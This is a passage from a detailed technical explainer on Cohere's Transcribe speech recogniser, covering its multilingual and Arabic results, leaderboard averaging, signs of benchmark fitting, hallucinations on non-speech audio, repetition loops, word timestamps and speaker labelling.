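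There is very little evidence about the effect of wrong language tags. Wiro, a company that sells online access to AI models, submitted a short English clip twice, tagged once as English and once as Spanish, and got the same English transcript both times, according to Wiro's *Cohere Transcribe*. The clip was clear synthetic speech, and clear audio can outweigh the tag because the tag only shifts probabilities. The tag probably matters more when the audio is ambiguous. English "see" and Spanish "sí" sound much alike, and if a caller mumbles one of them, the tag may be the decoder's only clue.

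Even a correct tag can cause errors. On a Malay benchmark, Zolkepli measured an error rate of 8.9% for Whisper large-v3 when it detected the language itself, and 14.9% when the prompt named Malay. With the Malay tag, Whisper translated the English words that speakers had mixed in. Transcribe doesn't offer translation, so it may be less prone to this mistake.

### Speech that mixes languages

Cohere trained Transcribe to expect one language per recording, but many bilingual people switch languages within a conversation, which linguists call code-switching. Cohere has seen the model correctly transcribe some speech that mixes English with another language, though the model card calls its performance on such audio "inconsistent". The model can transcribe mixed speech because the 14 languages share one vocabulary, so the decoder can output an English word at any step, regardless of the language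 tag.

Cohere (2026) published two examples of Transcribe's errors when it announced Transcribe Arabic, a version of the model with further training. In one, an Arabic speaker asks how to request "annual leave" through a system called "HRIS". The March model left out "annual leave" and spelled "HRIS" in Arabic letters, for a WER of 41.2%. In the other, about using AI at work, the March model wrote the first letter of "customer" in Arabic and the rest in Latin letters, and its WER was 69%. Cohere chose these examples to promote the newer model, so they don't show how often Transcribe makes such errors.

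### Cohere's multilingual results

For each language, Cohere averaged the error rate over up to four test sets. FLEURS contains Wikipedia sentences read aloud, Common Voice 17 contains sentences read by volunteers, Multilingual LibriSpeech contains audiobooks, and WenetSpeech contains Mandarin speech from the internet. Multilingual LibriSpeech includes French but not Greek, for example, so the averages for those two languages aren't directly comparable. Three of the four sets are recordings of people reading aloud, which are usually easier to transcribe than conversation.

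From these results, Cohere concluded that Transcribe matches or beats the best open model in each of the 13 languages other than English. The Open ASR Leaderboard's multilingual ranking allows a partial check. It covers five languages, and Transcribe was fourth at release and second among open models. Srivastav and colleagues list these WERs as of 27 March 2026:

| | ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | AssemblyAI Universal 3 Pro | Voxtral Small 24B | Transcribe | Canary 1B v2 | Whisper large-v3 |
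|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open model | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| German | 2.27% | 2.34% | 3.01% | 3.84% | 4.10% | 4.26% |
| French | 3.28% | 3.74% | 4.13% | 4.05% | 4.83% | 6.36% |
| Italian | 2.58% | 3.94% | 3.91% | 3.44% | 4.88% | 4.69% |
| Spanish | 2.33% | 2.34% | 3.04% | 2.81% | 3.25% | 3.65% |
| Portuguese | 2.83% | 3.63% | 4.40% | 5.60% | 6.33% | 4.96% |
| Average | 2.67% | 3.23% | 3.70% | 3.83% | 4.60% | 4.81% |

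Transcribe's five figures actually average 3.95%, but it would be fourth either way.

Among the open models in the paper, Transcribe had the lowest WER in French, Italian and Spanish. Voxtral Small, from the French company Mistral, did clearly better in German and Portuguese, and even Whisper did better in Portuguese. These results conflict with Cohere's conclusion, although the leaderboard uses a somewhat different mix of test sets. Transcribe is one-twelfth the size of Voxtral Small and processed the multilingual audio almost 12 times as fast.

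Cohere also asked annotators to compare transcripts from two models and choose the better one. In its main comparison, they looked for preserved meaning, correct names, suitable formatting and no invented text, some of which WER ignores. A score above 50% means they preferred Transcribe on average. Cohere reports strong results against open models in some of the model's languages, but doesn't say how many clips or annotators it used. A preference score doesn't measure how much better the preferred transcript was.

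### Handy's independent test

The *model detail* for Handy, a desktop speech-to-text program, is less favourable. It rates Transcribe best in one of the model's 14 languages and tied for best in two more. Whisper large-v3 had a lower error rate than Transcribe in ten of the 14. Handy's developer, CJ Pais, also wrote transcribe.cpp, a library for running many kinds of speech recogniser, according to *Announcing transcribe.cpp*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog.

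The page is undated, but it mentions Transcribe Arabic, so this version dates from July 2026 or later. Handy used only the FLEURS test recordings and a compressed copy of each model, with about 8 bits per weight. It also calculated 95% confidence intervals, which show how uncertain each error rate is because the number of clips is limited. Transcribe's results were:

| Language | Error rate | 95% interval |
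|---|---|---|
| Italian | 3.24% | 2.86–3.61% |
| Spanish | 3.97% | 3.56–4.39% |
| German | 5.06% | 4.53–5.65% |
| English | 5.08% | 4.56–5.59% |
| Japanese (CER) | 5.13% | 4.48–5.84% |
| Portuguese | 5.18% | 4.71–5.66% |
| French | 5.23% | 4.72–5.77% |
| Polish | 6.15% | 5.51–6.85% |
| Korean (CER) | 6.57% | 5.50–7.65% |
| Dutch | 7.16% | 6.15–8.15% |
| Vietnamese | 7.39% | 6.80–7.98% |
| Greek | 8.96% | 8.23–9.73% |
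| Mandarin (CER) | 11.18% | 10.19–12.21% |
| Arabic | 13.60% | 12.12–15.16% |

According to Handy, Transcribe is weakest relative to the leader in Japanese, where it has 2.2 times the leader's error rate. Handy's *best model by language* shows that this gap is mostly due to one exceptional rival, Fun-ASR-MLT-Nano, which had an error rate of 2.32%. The models in second to sixth place ranged from 4.81% to 5.44%. Transcribe was fourth of 20, and the other four models in that range all fall within its confidence interval.

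Rank can also make a result look worse than it is. Handy ranks Transcribe seventh of 12 in Italian but counts it as tied with the leader, Whisper large-v3, because their intervals overlap. In Vietnamese, Handy ranks Transcribe second of 15, behind Qwen3-ASR-1.7B at 6.15%.

The choice of test sets probably explains much of the difference between Handy's results and Cohere's. In Italian, Whisper had a lower WER than Transcribe on FLEURS (2.54% against 3.24%), but Transcribe had the lower WER on the leaderboard (3.44% against 4.69%). The leaderboard's Italian score combines FLEURS with audiobooks and CoVoST-2. If it is a simple average, and the two projects score FLEURS alike, Transcribe's WER averaged about 3.5% on the other two sets and Whisper's about 5.8%. All of Transcribe's advantage would then come from those two sets, and Cohere used training recordings from the audiobook collection.

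The compression is unlikely to be the reason. In Handy's tests of Transcribe Arabic, the 8-bit version had an Arabic WER of 11.06% and a 16-bit version had 11.02%. Text clean-up before scoring could matter more. In Wiro's Spanish test, the voice said "cuarenta y dos" and Transcribe wrote "42". If the correct transcript spells out the number and the scoring program doesn't convert numbers, this counts as three errors.

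The two projects also use different standards. Handy compares Transcribe with the best of up to 20 models in each language, so a model specialized in one language can outrank it. Even so, Cohere's statement that Transcribe matches the best open model in all 13 other languages looks too strong, and it is more accurate to call it competitive in most of them.

### Few languages or many

Whisper lists 99 languages, so Cohere gave up a lot of coverage by supporting only 14. Results from NVIDIA's models suggest that it may have gained accuracy in English. Parakeet's average English WER rose from 6.05% to 6.32% when NVIDIA expanded it from one language to 25, and Canary's rose from 6.50% to 7.15% when it went from four languages to 25. Srivastav and colleagues see this as a trade-off between specialisation and coverage, although other changes between the versions may also have contributed.

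Researchers call this effect the "curse of multilinguality". Languages compete for a model's limited capacity, and unrelated ones can interfere with each other. *BuzzASR* (Singh, Yadavalli and colleagues, 2026) tested the opposite approach by fine-tuning a separate copy of Whisper large-v3 for each of 102 languages. The best copy beat the original in 77 of them, and the median CER fell from 15.5% to 7.6%. The training and test recordings came from the same two collections, so some of the gain may come from learning their style. The gains were largest in the languages where Whisper was weakest, so a long language list doesn't mean that a model transcribes every language on it well.

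It has become easier to make a model accurate across many languages. Mistral's *Voxtral Transcribe 3*, a technical post from 1 December 2026, describes models for 53 languages, including 22 official EU languages. Users can name the language or let the model detect it. In Mistral's test on FLEURS, averaged over 45 languages, the Small version beat Whisper large-v3 and ElevenLabs Scribe v2 in both modes. Mistral built Small on a language model with 119 billion parameters, about 60 times the size of Transcribe. But the Mini version, built on a language model with only 3 billion, came third in the same comparison.

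Mistral didn't include Transcribe in its test, so the results don't show which model is more accurate in the languages they share. But they suggest that a fairly small model can now cover far more than 14 languages, which weakens the case for supporting so few.

### Transcribe Arabic

Cohere released a more specialised model, Transcribe Arabic, on 7 July 2026. Arabic speech is hard to transcribe because people write mostly in Modern Standard Arabic but speak about 30 varieties, which differ in pronunciation, vocabulary and grammar. Cohere continued training the March model on dialects, professional vocabulary, mixed Arabic and English, and varied recording conditions. The architecture stayed the same, but the new model officially supports only Arabic and English.

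The Open Universal Arabic ASR Leaderboard scores models on six test sets. A copy of Cohere's model card, Msaied2026's *Cohere Transcribe Arabic*, lists these WERs:

| Test set | Transcribe | Transcribe Arabic | Whisper large-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SADA (Saudi television) | 60.11% | 37.47% | 55.96% |
| Common Voice | 8.17% | 5.82% | 17.83% |
| MASC, clean (YouTube) | 8.66% | 19.60% | 24.66% |
| MASC, noisy (YouTube) | 19.01% | 27.07% | 34.63% |
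| MGB-2 (television news) | 25.33% | 15.54% | 16.26% |
| Casablanca (conversation in eight dialects) | 62.71% | 49.71% | 71.81% |
| Average | 30.67% | 25.87% | 36.86% |

Cohere's announcement has 15.54% for clean MASC, but only the card's 19.60% fits the published average.

The further training improved four results and made both MASC results much worse. The March model's score on clean MASC is an outlier, since all the other models on the card score between 19.6% and 27.5%. A likely explanation is that Cohere trained the March model on other recordings from the MASC collection, so it learned that collection's style of transcription. The training data may also have included some of the test recordings, although Cohere says it checked for this. Excluding the two MASC sets, the further training lowered the average WER from 39.1% to 27.1%, a much larger gain than the full average shows.

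Arabic WER also fell in Handy's FLEURS test, from 13.60% to 11.06%, though the confidence intervals overlap slightly. The smaller gain makes sense because FLEURS contains read sentences, while most of Cohere's extra work was on dialects and everyday speech. English accuracy didn't suffer; WER was 4.88%, compared with 5.08% before.

In Cohere's own comparisons, native speakers preferred Transcribe Arabic to Whisper in 95.8% of tests. For English with an Arabic accent, evaluators preferred it to the March model in 77.2% of tests, but to Whisper in only 52.6%. Its WER in the "annual leave" example was 5.9%, down from 41.2%. Cohere now lists code-switching as supported, although the model card still warns of inconsistent results.

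On the Casablanca set, the model still makes about one error for every two words. Its CER is 20.7%, so many of the wrong words are partly right. Arabic dialects have no standard spelling, so some of the errors may also be acceptable alternatives.

### An adapter for Moroccan Arabic

01Yassine adapted Cohere's Transcribe Arabic to Moroccan Arabic, or Darija, with just three hours of speech from YouTube. On 114 clips, the adapted model lowered Transcribe Arabic's WER from 49.1% to 38.3% and its CER from 20.2% to 14.4%.

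An adapter is a small set of new weights that a developer trains while leaving the original weights unchanged. One common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix W:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If W has 1,024 rows and columns, it contains about 1.05 million weights. With B 16 columns wide and A 16 rows high, the two new matrices together have only 32,768 weights, or 3% as many. The best Moroccan adapter uses LoRA in the decoder and a convolution-based method called MultiConv in the encoder. 01Yassine also trained three alternatives on the same data:

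| Trained parts | CER |
|---|---|
| None (Transcribe Arabic) | 20.2% |
| Decoder, LoRA | 20.2% |
| Encoder, LoRA | 17.4% |
| Both, LoRA | 16.5% |
| Encoder, MultiConv; decoder, LoRA | 14.4% |

Training the decoder alone made no difference, which suggests that the model's main difficulty was with the sounds of Moroccan speech. The test is small, so the gap between 17.4% and 16.5% could be due to chance.

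Adapters may also help a model stay accurate in its other languages. When Zolkepli fine-tuned whole models on 50 new languages, the median model's CER on English, Spanish, French and German rose by 5.7 percentage points. Adapters with 4% as many weights as the full model came within 1.1 points of full fine-tuning on the new languages, and two of the three models tested this way lost less accuracy on the old ones.

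## How accurate it is in English

On 26 March 2026, Transcribe had the lowest average WER in the English ranking of the Open ASR Leaderboard, at 5.42%. Reports from December 2026 list the same model at 6.26%. Both numbers are averages over several test sets, and the mix of test sets changed between those dates.

### How the leaderboard computes its average

In March the English ranking used eight public test sets, with nearly all the audio cut into clips of at most 30 seconds. Srivastav and colleagues list their contents:

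| Test set | Recordings | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| AMI | Meetings | 9 |
| Earnings-22 | Company earnings calls | 5 |
| GigaSpeech | Audiobooks, podcasts and YouTube | 40 |
| LibriSpeech clean | Audiobooks | 5.4 |
| LibriSpeech other | Noisier audiobooks | 5.1 |
| SPGISpeech | Financial meetings | 100 |
| TED-LIUM | TED talks | 3 |
| VoxPopuli | European Parliament speeches | 5 |

Developers who want a model listed submit a test script and their own scores. The maintainers run the script themselves, so the ranking doesn't rely on self-reported scores. The leaderboard paper has several authors who work for NVIDIA, Mistral or OpenAI. These companies all have models in the ranking, but the scripts are public and anyone can repeat the tests.

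The text clean-up before scoring, described earlier, can change the WER considerably. Suppose the correct transcript is "Um, the Harbour train leaves from platform two." and the output is "the harbor train leaves from platform 2". Without the clean-up, these differ by three edits in eight words, a WER of 37.5%. The program removes the "um", the capitals and the punctuation, switches to American spelling and writes the number as a digit. The two texts then match, so the WER is zero.

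The leaderboard computes a WER for each test set and takes the plain average:

$$\text{Average WER} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=1}^{8} \text{WER}_k$$

Every set has the same weight, so three hours of TED talks count as much as 100 hours of financial meetings.

### Transcribe's eight scores

Cohere published these scores on release day, with the lowest of the four in bold:

| Test set | Transcribe | Zoom Scribe v1 | Granite 4.0 1B Speech | Whisper large-v3 |
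|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI | **8.15%** | 10.03% | 8.44% | 15.95% |
| Earnings-22 | 10.84% | 9.53% | **8.48%** | 11.29% |
| GigaSpeech | **9.33%** | 9.61% | 10.14% | 10.02% |
| LibriSpeech clean | **1.25%** | 1.63% | 1.42% | 2.01% |
| LibriSpeech other | **2.37%** | 2.81% | 2.85% | 3.91% |
| SPGISpeech | 3.08% | **1.59%** | 3.89% | 2.94% |
| TED-LIUM | **2.49%** | 3.22% | 3.10% | 3.86% |
| VoxPopuli | 5.87% | **5.37%** | 5.84% | 9.54% |
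| Average | **5.42%** | 5.47% | 5.52% | 7.44% |

Transcribe's eight scores add up to 43.38, and 43.38 / 8 = 5.42.

Transcribe beats Whisper on seven of the eight sets, and its average error rate is 27% lower. Almost half of the total difference comes from AMI, where Whisper makes nearly twice as many errors. Some of that gap may reflect transcription style, because AMI's reference transcripts keep speakers' hesitations and repetitions, and Srivastav and colleagues note that some recognisers deliberately remove them. The normaliser removes fillers such as "um", but if a speaker says "we we should go" and a model writes "we should go", the missing "we" can still count as a deletion.

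Transcribe has a lower error rate than Zoom's commercial model on five test sets and a higher one on three. Its worst result against Zoom's model is on SPGISpeech, where Zoom's makes about half as many errors. Unfamiliar financial vocabulary can't fully explain this gap, because Transcribe's error rate is only 14% higher than Zoom's on Earnings-22, which also consists of business calls. Zoom may have trained on recordings or transcripts more like those in SPGISpeech, but its training data aren't public.

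Granite wins only on Earnings-22 and, by 0.03 points, on VoxPopuli. Its error rate on Earnings-22 is 22% lower than Transcribe's, so a company transcribing earnings calls would have had good reason to test Granite first, even though it ranked lower.

### How much a lead of 0.05 points can mean

Transcribe led Zoom by 0.05 percentage points, or one word in 2,000. The order at the top depends on how the leaderboard combines the sets:

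| Method | Transcribe | Zoom | Granite | Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight sets, equal weight | 5.42% | 5.47% | 5.52% | 7.44% |
| Same scores without AMI | 5.03% | 4.82% | 5.10% | 6.22% |
| Eight sets, weighted by hours | 5.01% | 4.30% | 5.64% | 5.71% |

Without the meetings, Transcribe would also fall behind NVIDIA's Canary Qwen and ElevenLabs Scribe v2, and rank fourth of the nine systems in Cohere's table. Weighting by hours isn't obviously better than equal weights, because SPGISpeech alone would then account for 58% of the result. But Transcribe loses first place under other reasonable methods, so its ranking is weak evidence of which model is more accurate in general.

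A different sample of meetings or speeches would also give slightly different scores. Assuming 150 words per minute, the test sets range from about 27,000 words for TED-LIUM to 900,000 for SPGISpeech. If errors on different words were independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference between Transcribe's average and Zoom's would be about ±0.09 points, which is larger than the lead. The real margin could be wider, because errors cluster in difficult clips, or narrower, because both models transcribed the same clips, but the two were practically tied either way.

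The 2.02-point lead over Whisper is far too large to be due to sampling error. It remains under both changes in the table, though weighting by hours reduces it to 0.7 points.

### Longer recordings and a separate test

Transcribe rarely has to split the 30-second clips, so scores on them don't measure how much the cuts described earlier reduce accuracy. Scores in a separate ranking for long English recordings do reflect this effect. That ranking uses earnings calls, whole TED talks and 159 hours of sociolinguistic interviews.

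In Srivastav and colleagues' selection of results from March, Transcribe had a WER of 9.73% on these long recordings. That was the lowest of the open models they list, ahead of NVIDIA's Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 at 10.7% and Whisper large-v3 at 11.2%. Four commercial systems did better, led by ElevenLabs Scribe v2 at 7.32%. On short clips, Transcribe had been the best model, 0.41 points ahead of Scribe v2. Srivastav and colleagues suggest several possible reasons for the difference, including how models split audio, how much context they use and how they handle hesitations.

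Transcribe compared less favourably with other models in Handy's independent English test than it did on the leaderboard. Its WER was 5.08%, 1.6 times that of the best model, which implies a WER of about 3.2% for that model. Even the lower end of Transcribe's 95% confidence interval, 4.56%, is well above that, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

### Signs that the model learned the tests' habits

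A model can also score well by learning how a particular test set is transcribed. *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition* (Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird, August 2026), a study by Hugging Face and the voice AI company Hume, tested 11 open models for this, including Transcribe.

The main test uses mistakes in VoxPopuli's reference transcripts. In one clip, a member of the European Parliament says "Thank you, Mr President", but the reference leaves out "Thank you". A recogniser that relies only on the audio should write the missing words. Transcribe left them out, as did five of the other models.

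The researchers then had a speech synthesiser read the full sentence, including "Thank you", in three kinds of voice. Transcribe's output changed with the voice:

| Version of the sentence | "Thank you" in Transcribe's output |
|---|---|
| Original recording | No |
| Synthetic copy of the same speaker's voice | No |
| Synthetic copy of a more recent parliamentary speaker's voice | Yes |
| Generic synthetic voice | Yes |

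The model can therefore recognise the words. Something in the original recording, such as the voice or the acoustics of the chamber, seems to make it follow the patterns in VoxPopuli's transcripts. In another clip, the speaker says "more than one thousand six hundred amendments", but the reference transcript has the nonsensical "more than 1 amendments". Transcribe wrote the same, while Whisper wrote "1,600".

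To find such mistakes on a larger scale, Lebryk and colleagues looked for places where several recognisers that follow the audio closely all disagreed with the reference. They checked a sample of these places against human annotations. The method flagged possible mistakes in 40% of the VoxPopuli clips they analysed, affecting about 3% of the words. Models that had adapted to the benchmark reproduced the faulty text 18–30% of the time, and those with the lowest VoxPopuli WER tended to do so most often.

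This effect could be larger than Transcribe's original lead. If 3% of the reference words are wrong and a model reproduces 18–30% of those mistakes, it avoids about 0.5 to 0.9 points of WER on VoxPopuli. Because VoxPopuli is one of the eight test sets, that lowers the model's average WER by 0.07 to 0.11 points. Zoom's model was not in the study and may have learned to reproduce the same mistakes, so Transcribe may not owe its first place to this effect.

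The study found similar behaviour on LibriSpeech, where Transcribe had its lowest error rates. When the researchers silenced spoken numbers in the recordings, some of the strongest models still wrote the correct number about 30–40% of the time. The rate fell for several models on newly collected recordings, so guessing from the surrounding words can't fully explain the correct answers. Another test used "any one" and "anyone", which sound identical and both appear in LibriSpeech's reference transcripts. Some models matched the reference spelling more often than chance would predict.

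All of this can happen even if the test clips are not in the training data. A corpus's training and test sets usually come from the same kind of source and follow the same transcription habits, so a model can learn those habits from the training set alone. Cohere's check for overlapping audio would not prevent that. Lebryk and colleagues recommend separating the sets by speaker or by date. The leaderboard now has a "Benchmark fitting" tab that reports two of these measurements for every model.

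Hugging Face had already added another safeguard in May, when *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) introduced 11 private test sets. They contain about 30 hours of scripted and conversational speech from two data companies, Appen and DataoceanAI, in American, British, Canadian, Australian and Indian accents. Developers can't download the recordings, so they can't tune a model to them directly. But the two companies sell speech data to developers, and a model trained on similar recordings could have an advantage. Partly for that reason, Hugging Face left the private sets out of the default average and let users switch them on.

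Zoom Scribe v1 rises from fourth to first when a user includes Appen's sets, according to a July 2026 survey by the technology site MarkTechPost, republished by gmagazine. Zoom and Transcribe had been almost level in March, so this change is another reason not to read much into which of them came first.

### The human preference test

In Cohere's main preference test, trained annotators chose between Transcribe's transcripts of real-world audio and a rival model's. They judged mainly how well each transcript preserved the meaning, but also considered formatting.

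Transcribe won 61% of these comparisons on average, according to gmagazine. It won 78% against Granite 4.0 1B Speech and 64% against Whisper large-v3. Both figures are above the average, so it must have won less than 61% against at least one other model.

Cohere argues that the consistency between human judgments and automated scores shows that the model's gains carry over to practical use. Both rank Transcribe above Granite and Whisper, but by different margins. Granite was only 0.10 points behind Transcribe on the leaderboard but lost 78% of the human comparisons, while Whisper was 2.02 points behind and lost 64%.

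Formatting is a possible explanation. In the transcripts that Lebryk and colleagues published, a later Granite model, 4.1 2B, wrote everything in lower case without punctuation, while Whisper used both capitals and punctuation. If Granite 4.0 produced similar text in Cohere's test, annotators may have marked it down for missing capitals and punctuation, which don't affect leaderboard scores. That would be a fair reason to prefer Transcribe, but it would be weak evidence of which model recognised more words correctly.

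The precision of the 61% figure depends on the number of recordings, which Cohere hasn't published. With 100 independent comparisons, the 95% interval would run from about 51% to 71%, barely distinguishable from a tie. With 1,000, it would run from about 58% to 64%. Cohere also doesn't state how often the annotators agreed, how it counted ties or whether it hid the models' names. Because Cohere chose the recordings itself, the test is weaker evidence than the leaderboard, where outsiders ran the model on public data.

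### Why the same model now has 6.26%

The figure of 6.26% comes from *Cohere's Free Transcribe 2 Beats Whisper and Tops the Open Speech Leaderboard* (Faisal, 2026), a news article published the day after Cohere announced Transcribe 2. The increase doesn't mean that the March model became less accurate.

One cause is the removal of TED-LIUM. By July 2026 the leaderboard's test run no longer included it, according to gmagazine. Transcribe's 2.49% on TED-LIUM was one of its lowest scores, so removing it raises the average of the other seven:

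$$\frac{43.38 - 2.49}{7} = 5.84$$

Removing TED-LIUM also weakened the leaderboard's protection against contaminated results. The leaderboard's designers had included the dataset partly because its licence forbids commercial use, which made companies less likely to have trained on it.

This accounts for 0.42 of the 0.84 points, and the cause of the other half is unclear. Hugging Face said in May that it would keep adding datasets and was working on noisier recordings. If the seven scores stayed the same, adding one set on which Transcribe had a WER of about 9.2% would bring the average to 6.26%. Including the private sets by default could also have raised the average, although Hugging Face had decided against that in May.

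Corrected reference transcripts are a less likely explanation for the rise in the seven-set average from 5.84% to 6.26%. To account for the whole rise, the corrections would have to increase Transcribe's VoxPopuli error rate by 2.9 points. But the suspected mistakes affect only about 3% of the words in VoxPopuli, and even models that had adapted to the benchmark reproduced fewer than a third of these mistakes.

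### The ranking in December 2026

Transcribe held first place for about five weeks, until IBM released Granite Speech 4.1 2B, which had an average word error rate of 5.33% on the eight test sets, compared with 5.42% for Transcribe. On the seven sets other than TED-LIUM, gmagazine reports averages of 5.04% for ARK-ASR-3B, 5.65% for Granite 4.1 and 5.84% for Transcribe. Another new model, MOSS-Transcribe-preview-2B, also ranked above Granite, but its developers had fine-tuned it on the training sets of the leaderboard's benchmarks.

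Cohere announced on 7 December that Transcribe 2 was the most accurate open-weight model on the leaderboard. Faisal gives these scores:

| Model | Average English WER, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Transcribe 2 | 4.39% |
| Transcribe 2 Nano | 5.22% |
| Transcribe (March 2026) | 6.26% |

Transcribe 2 ranks third overall, behind two commercial services, and makes about 30% fewer errors than the March model. Nano also beats the March model with less than a quarter as many parameters. These four systems all rank above the March model, so it is fifth at best, and probably lower, since at least three other open models had passed it by July.

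Two other companies introduced new recognisers shortly before Transcribe 2. NVIDIA (2026) presented Nemotron 3.5 Transcribe on 28 October. Cohere's announcement implies that Nemotron ranks below Transcribe 2 if Nemotron's weights are open and the leaderboard includes it. Mistral followed with Voxtral Transcribe 3 on 1 December, but the model's average over 45 languages doesn't show where it would rank in English.

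## What the model leaves out and what Transcribe 2 added

Cohere describes the March model as "eager to transcribe, even non-speech sounds". A leaderboard of speech clips can't measure this behaviour, and the word error rate (WER) is undefined for clips without words because the formula would divide by zero. The model also lacks word timestamps, speaker labels and live streaming. Transcribe 2 added word timestamps and appears to have largely solved the problem with non-speech sounds, but it still doesn't label speakers.

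### Text from silence and noise

KevinLi11, who adapted the model to Huawei's chips, tested it on three seconds of synthetic sound made up of 440 and 880 Hz tones with random noise. The model transcribed this as the Arabic phrase نهايه الدرس, "the end of the lesson". It produced the same text on an ordinary processor and on the Huawei chip, so a calculation error on one chip is unlikely to be the cause.

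Researchers call this hallucination. Koudounas, La Quatra and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Benchmark for Speech Foundation Models*, define it as fluent, coherent text unrelated to the audio. They consider it potentially more harmful than ordinary errors because the text remains plausible. A reader can guess what went wrong in "the last train to leads", but has no such clue when the model invents a sentence in correct English.

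For a clip without speech, the correct output is an end marker straight after the prompt. The probability of an empty transcript is therefore the probability of a single token:

$$p(\text{empty} \mid X) = p(\text{end marker} \mid \text{prompt}, X)$$

The decoder learns to give that token a high probability only if the training data include clips with empty transcripts. The background noise Cohere added in training doesn't help, because it was mixed into speech.

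Once the model has produced the first word, it can predict the rest from the text alone. After "the end of", "the lesson" is a reasonable continuation whatever the audio contains. The phrase may come from recorded lessons in the training data, though KevinLi11's test can't confirm this.

CTC models and transducers have an advantage here because they can output a blank at any encoder position, and every pause in an ordinary training clip trains them to do so. Pauses don't train an attention encoder-decoder (AED) model to output nothing, because the correct next token after a pause is the next word.

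Unclear speech can cause a milder form of the same problem. *MondegreensEval*, a benchmark of 190 pairs of phrases that sound nearly alike but differ in meaning, measures how often the language patterns a decoder has learned override weak evidence in the audio. It tests five versions of Whisper but not Transcribe, though the risk applies to any recogniser whose decoder learns which words tend to follow others.

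Most research on speech models that produce text from silence also concerns Whisper. In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) measured how much each self-attention head in the decoder of Whisper large-v3 contributes to these hallucinations. They wanted to reduce hallucination by changing the model, without adding filters before or after it.

### Noise gates and speech detectors

Cohere recommends filtering audio through a noise gate or a voice activity detector (VAD) before it reaches the model. A noise gate mutes audio below a chosen volume, so it removes a faint hum but not loud music or a slamming door. It can also mute a quiet speaker.

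Muting may not be enough even for a silent clip, because the feature extractor still adds dither, which normalisation then amplifies. Skipping the clip is safer.

A VAD is a small model that estimates how likely each short stretch of audio is to contain speech. A program then sends Transcribe only the stretches that score above a threshold. This handles loud noise better than a gate, but a low threshold lets through laughter, singing or a television in the background, and a high one can remove a softly spoken "no" or the first consonant of a sentence. The VAD also adds cuts, and each cut removes context and can produce false punctuation.

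This filter matters more for long recordings than for short ones. Hugging Face's splitter chooses where to cut but doesn't check whether a piece contains speech. Pieces last at most 35 seconds, so if a caller spends 70 seconds on hold, at least one piece will contain no speech from either side.

Another option is to filter the text afterwards. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025), in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, found that certain phrases recur when Whisper processes non-speech sounds. They collected these in a "bag of hallucinations" and used it to clean up transcripts. The same method could work for Transcribe with a new list of phrases. A simple version would also delete a listed phrase when someone really says it, for example when a teacher announces the end of the lesson.

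### Repetition loops

A decoder can also repeat a phrase until it reaches the length limit. Self-attention makes each new token depend on the earlier ones, so a phrase that has appeared twice may be more likely to appear again. Cross-attention doesn't have to move forward through the audio, so it may not break the pattern. *Hallucinations in speech recognition*, an explainer from the speech recognition company Soniox, attributes fluent text and loops to the same mechanism.

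Greedy decoding makes a repetition loop harder to escape. With Cohere's example limit of 256 new tokens, an eight-token phrase could appear 32 times. The repetition stays within one piece of a long recording because the model transcribes the next piece without any earlier text.

The independent program parakeet-rs checks for loops after each new token. It compares the last eight tokens with the eight before them, then the last nine with the previous nine, and so on up to half the output. If two stretches match exactly, it deletes the second one and stops. How much repetition remains depends on the length of the phrase:

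| Length of the phrase | Copies before the program stops | Copies left in the transcript |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 16 | 8 |
| 2 tokens | 8 | 4 |
| 3 tokens | 6 | 3 |
| 10 tokens | 2 | 1 |

The eight-token minimum preserves short, natural repeats such as "no, no, no", but it leaves several copies of a short loop in the text. The check also misses loops that change slightly each time, such as "platform two, platform three, platform four".

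### Word timestamps

Subtitles and searchable recordings require a time for each word. A CTC model or transducer produces each token at a particular encoder position, which gives at least an approximate time. Transcribe's decoder produces text without a fixed link to encoder positions, and Cohere didn't provide a timestamp mode, even though the prompt has a slot for one.

The usual addition is forced alignment, in which a second model matches the finished transcript to the audio. That model estimates which sounds are present at each moment, and a program finds the best way to fit the known words to those estimates in order. Suppose the words are "to Leeds" and the audio covers five positions of 80 milliseconds:

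| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "to" | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Probability of "Leeds" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If "Leeds" starts at position 3, the product of the probabilities is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.41. Starting at position 2 gives 0.10, and starting at position 4 gives 0.17. Position 3 has the highest product, so the program places the start of "Leeds" at 160 milliseconds. Real aligners work the same way, but with letters or speech sounds instead of whole words.

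Forced alignment needs a model that covers the recording's language. It also assumes that the transcript is correct, so a basic aligner assigns times even to words that nobody spoke.

In a Hacker News discussion of the March release, one user expected developers to build a package for Transcribe like WhisperX, which combines Whisper with separate models for alignment and speaker labels. Another pointed to whisper-timestamped, which produces timestamps without an extra model. It uses the decoder's cross-attention weights, which show roughly where in the audio each token came from, and finds a path through them that moves forward in time. The same approach should be possible with Transcribe, but the timestamps would be fairly coarse because its encoder positions are 80 milliseconds apart.

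### Speaker labels

Transcribe does not perform diarisation, which means working out who spoke when. It writes everyone's words as one stream of text, and averaging the stereo channels removes a useful clue to who is speaking. Long recordings are also split into pieces, so even if the model could label two voices within one piece, it could not match them to the speakers labelled in the previous piece.

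A separate diarisation model can list who spoke when, such as "speaker A, 0 to 4.2 seconds; speaker B, 4.2 to 9 seconds". Combining that list with a transcript requires the time of each word, so the missing timestamps make this harder too. One solution is to cut the audio wherever the speaker changes and transcribe each turn separately, but this gives the model less context and doesn't work well when people talk over each other.

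uv-scripts' *Transcription*, a collection of ready-made scripts, avoids the problem by switching models. It uses Transcribe for plain text and MOSS-Transcribe-Diarize when the user also wants speakers and times.

A third-party version of Transcribe, syvai's cohere-transcribe-diarize, adds speaker labels to the model itself. According to FriendliAI's *Dedicated Endpoints*, its scripts for long recordings use 28-second windows and compute a vector for each voice. They then group similar vectors so that a speaker keeps the same label throughout. The distance between two voice vectors a and b is

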